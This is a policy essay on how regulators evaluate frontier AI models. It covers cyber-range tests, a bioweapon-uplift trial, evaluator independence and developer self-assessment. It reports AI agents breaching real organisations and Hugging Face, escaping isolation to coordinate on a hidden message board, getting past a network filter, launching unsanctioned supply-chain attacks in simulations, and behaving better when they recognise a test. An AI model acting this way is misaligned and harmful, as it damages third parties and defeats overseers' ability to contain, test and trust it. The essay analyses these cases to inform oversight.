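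Ten attempts are too few to measure an improvement reliably. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do this much better by luck almost one time in five. But a single success is enough to show that a model can carry out a long attack without help.

AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation called Zero Energy. The simulated company had strong defences. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find, so the model had to work out its own way to administrative control of the research department's computers. AISI published results for three OpenAI models on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The table's run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and its times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened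 cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also let the models start further inside than AISI intended, though without a password. The results therefore show that both Astra models can take over a well-protected network from a foothold inside it when no security team is watching, but not that a criminal could do the same with the public version.

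Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) acted on the results the same day. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, it advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take old systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them. But the British government could only warn possible victims, because it has no power to restrict a model. The warning also came almost three months after OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra.

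AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release for a different danger, attacking systems nobody had told it to attack. Another AI simulated all the systems, so the model could do no real harm (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people use (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. AISI had again switched off the safeguards, so these figures measure what the model attempts, not how often an attack would succeed.

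### A biology trial too small for a verdict

It is much harder to measure whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, because the answer depends on what people can do in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of virology tasks. About half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the others only the internet. In the AI group 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

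Those percentages represent about four and five people. With so few successes, the 95% margin of error ranges from AI cutting the novices' success rate by three-quarters to nearly tripling it. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, which hints at a small benefit, but chance could also explain those differences.

If a law barred any model that doubled novices' success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial the size of Active Site's would detect such a model only about a quarter of the time. Testers would need about 640 novices to detect it 80% of the time. They would also need several months, and developers had already replaced the models Active Site tested by the time it published its results in early 2026.

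The result of such a trial would also depend on who has to prove what. Based on Active Site's data, the model would pass if officials had to show that it was dangerous, but fail if the developer had to show that it did not double novices' success.

Developers can deal with this uncertainty by adding safeguards before they have proof of danger. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model would give novices significant help with such weapons. A law could require the same, but "cannot rule out" is such a low threshold that a strict regulator could apply it to almost any capable model.

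### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave well only in the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 samples of text, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at telling the two apart.

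If a model can recognise when it is being tested, a safety test could greatly understate how often it breaks its rules. For example, if a model would break its rules in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always follows them in those cases, testers would see violations in only 1% of runs.

This is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model might fail an ability test on purpose, but it can't fake a successful network takeover, so the successes in Zero Energy are more informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. Developers can also test a model while suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising tests. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Outside evaluators can run that check only if the developer gives them unusually deep access.

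### Tests that models outgrow

AISI's cyber tests lost much of their value within months. By May 2026 the best models did so well that the tests could no longer measure how much better the next model was. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

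A test that every new model can complete can still be useful in law. For example, a rule that requires safeguards for any model able to take over a hardened network still works. But once a much stronger model needs much stronger safeguards, the test can't distinguish it from weaker models that also complete the test.

The result also depends on how much computing power testers let the model use. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 73.1 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a limit of up to 100 million tokens for AISI's earlier 32-step test. If AISI had stopped each Zero Energy run at 50 million tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed at least half of them. If a law requires a test without saying how hard the tester must try, a model could fail because it was stopped too early and seem less dangerous than it is.

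### Evaluators' time, staff and independence

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 said that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

Zero Energy suggests that short reviews can work if the test already exists. Even the slower Astra model typically needed less than two days, so AISI could have run the whole test several times within the 30 days that the American order of June 2026 allows, but it could not have built the test in that time. A government that wants fast reviews therefore has to pay for staff and tests long before any particular model arrives. A biology trial would not fit into a 30-day review.

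Private evaluators could add capacity, but like the auditors in Illinois, they may have a conflict of interest. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind A.B. 1405, sees a conflict in their contracts with developers. Governor Newsom signed that bill and S.B. 813 in September 2026, so California will set standards for auditors' independence. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

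Governments would still have to hire from the same small pool of people. *Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's study of California's S.B. 53, lists 12 people in its writing group. By the time the study came out in November, one had moved to the state office that receives incident reports and another to Anthropic.

### Developers grading themselves

S.B. 53 lets developers design their own safety practices because they know the most about their models. The Carnegie study defends this as a way to learn about the risks before legislators commit to detailed rules that may soon be wrong. In return, developers must disclose their evidence so that the government can verify their claims.

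So far California relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state will have to rely on whistleblowers, press reports and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie study, which is much more favorable to the law, also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents.

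The European Commission has much stronger powers to investigate, but developers in Europe also set many of their own criteria. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) proposes a public list of these choices, such as what counts as safe and when a company has tested enough. Developers would have to disclose each choice, which would help officials compare companies, but they could still choose lax standards.

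Khan notes that the independent audits OpenAI proposed for a federal law would not check whether a company's public report was complete or its redactions were justified. She suggests that companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator, as the EU's Code already requires for safety reports.

In November 2026 a group of experts appointed by Newsom went further, recommending that the state set the minimum standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). In theory, developers would no longer assess their own models, but the state would have to write standards for dangers that nobody can yet measure well. Khan includes loss of control and recursive self-improvement among these dangers.

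### Documents that outsiders can't check

The few studies of compliance in Europe cover documentation rather than safety. For *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for the public summaries of training data that the AI Act requires. They found five to assess, and four met the standard, including summaries from small open-source teams. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none that followed the Commission's template. In August, once it could impose fines, the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about missing detail. The disclosure rule is working, though slowly, because a missing document is easy to spot.

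Judging a document's quality is much harder. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of AI models for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models. Models from signatories of the EU's Code averaged 27.6 points, marginally more than the 26.3 for the others. Signatories were more open about how to use their models but less open about training data and computing power. This is probably partly because more of the other models were open-weight, and publishing weights requires some documentation. The scores also leave out the confidential safety reports that signatories send to the AI Office, so the public still can't tell whether the Code has made testing more rigorous.

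Some duties are too vague for even a willing company to follow. A study that the European Commission published in October 2026 examined the Code's rules on who in a company is responsible for risk. It found that the central measure needed clarification and supplied a detailed checklist that borrows from other safety-critical industries. Such guidance is probably the easiest remedy for vagueness, because the Commission can revise it without amending the law.

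### Incidents before release

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR concluded seemed mainly intended to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in took place from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

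On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

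Even a perfect assessment at release would not have prevented the break-ins disclosed in July, because the tests themselves were the dangerous activity. The main rules differ in how much they require before release:

| Rule | Duties before release | Duties tied to release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Notification, safety framework, quick tests, security, incident reports | Full assessment and Model Report |
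| California, S.B. 53 | Framework covering internal use, regular summaries to the state, incident reports | Public risk summary |
| New York and Illinois | Similar to California's, but not in force until 2027 or later | Public risk summary |
| China's launch filing | None for a model used only in-house | Security assessment and official approval |
| US order of June 2026 | None | Voluntary government access before partners get the model |

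OpenAI's first report on the Hugging Face attack was due by 25 July if the EU Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied. The deadline may not have applied if the models were not yet on the European market. The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August.

California's rule was probably weaker. Nobody was hurt, so the break-in did not count as a reportable loss of control. It might have counted as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, since the agents communicated when they were supposed to be isolated. In that case OpenAI had until 4 August to report it. The law exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. Goodwin (2025) notes that a report must state whether the incident involved internal use, so legislators clearly expected some incidents before release, but they set the threshold too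 high to cover this one.

Lawmakers could require a full assessment before any internal use, as Amodei has proposed. But developers learn what a model can do largely by using it, so a long assessment would delay some of the work that makes models safer. Rules for the tests themselves would cause less delay. A regulator could require developers to run every hacking test on an isolated network, with someone watching and a way to stop the test. Newsom's experts made a similar recommendation when they asked for verified plans to contain and shut down models.

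AISI already takes such precautions. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, and its test for unauthorised attacks used only simulated systems. However, a fully simulated world is less realistic, so a model may more easily recognise it as a test.

### Lessons from drugs and aircraft

Drug and aircraft regulators control dangerous testing as well as sales. An American company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. An aircraft maker needs permission for test flights. Similar controls on testing would suit AI well, since the July incidents happened during testing.

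In both industries the manufacturer must also prove that its product is safe enough to sell. Anthropic's draft federal bill would instead put the burden of proof on the government, although Khan compares the company's earlier framework to aviation regulation. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Zero Energy results alone would probably not meet that standard, because they show an ability to attack but not that an attack is likely.

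The scientific methods behind drug and aircraft approval are harder to copy for AI. A late-stage drug trial often has thousands of participants, who take the same pill that patients will take later. An AI model, unlike a drug, may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. After release, users also connect it to new tools, and some try to make it do harm. Aircraft engineers must show that a catastrophic failure of a system is extremely improbable, usually taken as less than once in a billion flight hours. They can estimate this from the measured failure rates of parts, but nobody has comparable figures for AI models.

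Aviation also shows the danger of relying on a manufacturer's expertise. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, and Congress then tightened the certification rules. AI regulators depend on developers even more, because developers employ most of the people who understand the newest models.

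After a crash, investigators who work for neither the manufacturer nor the regulator can demand the evidence, and they publish what went wrong. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was similar, but METR could not have forced OpenAI to hand over its records.
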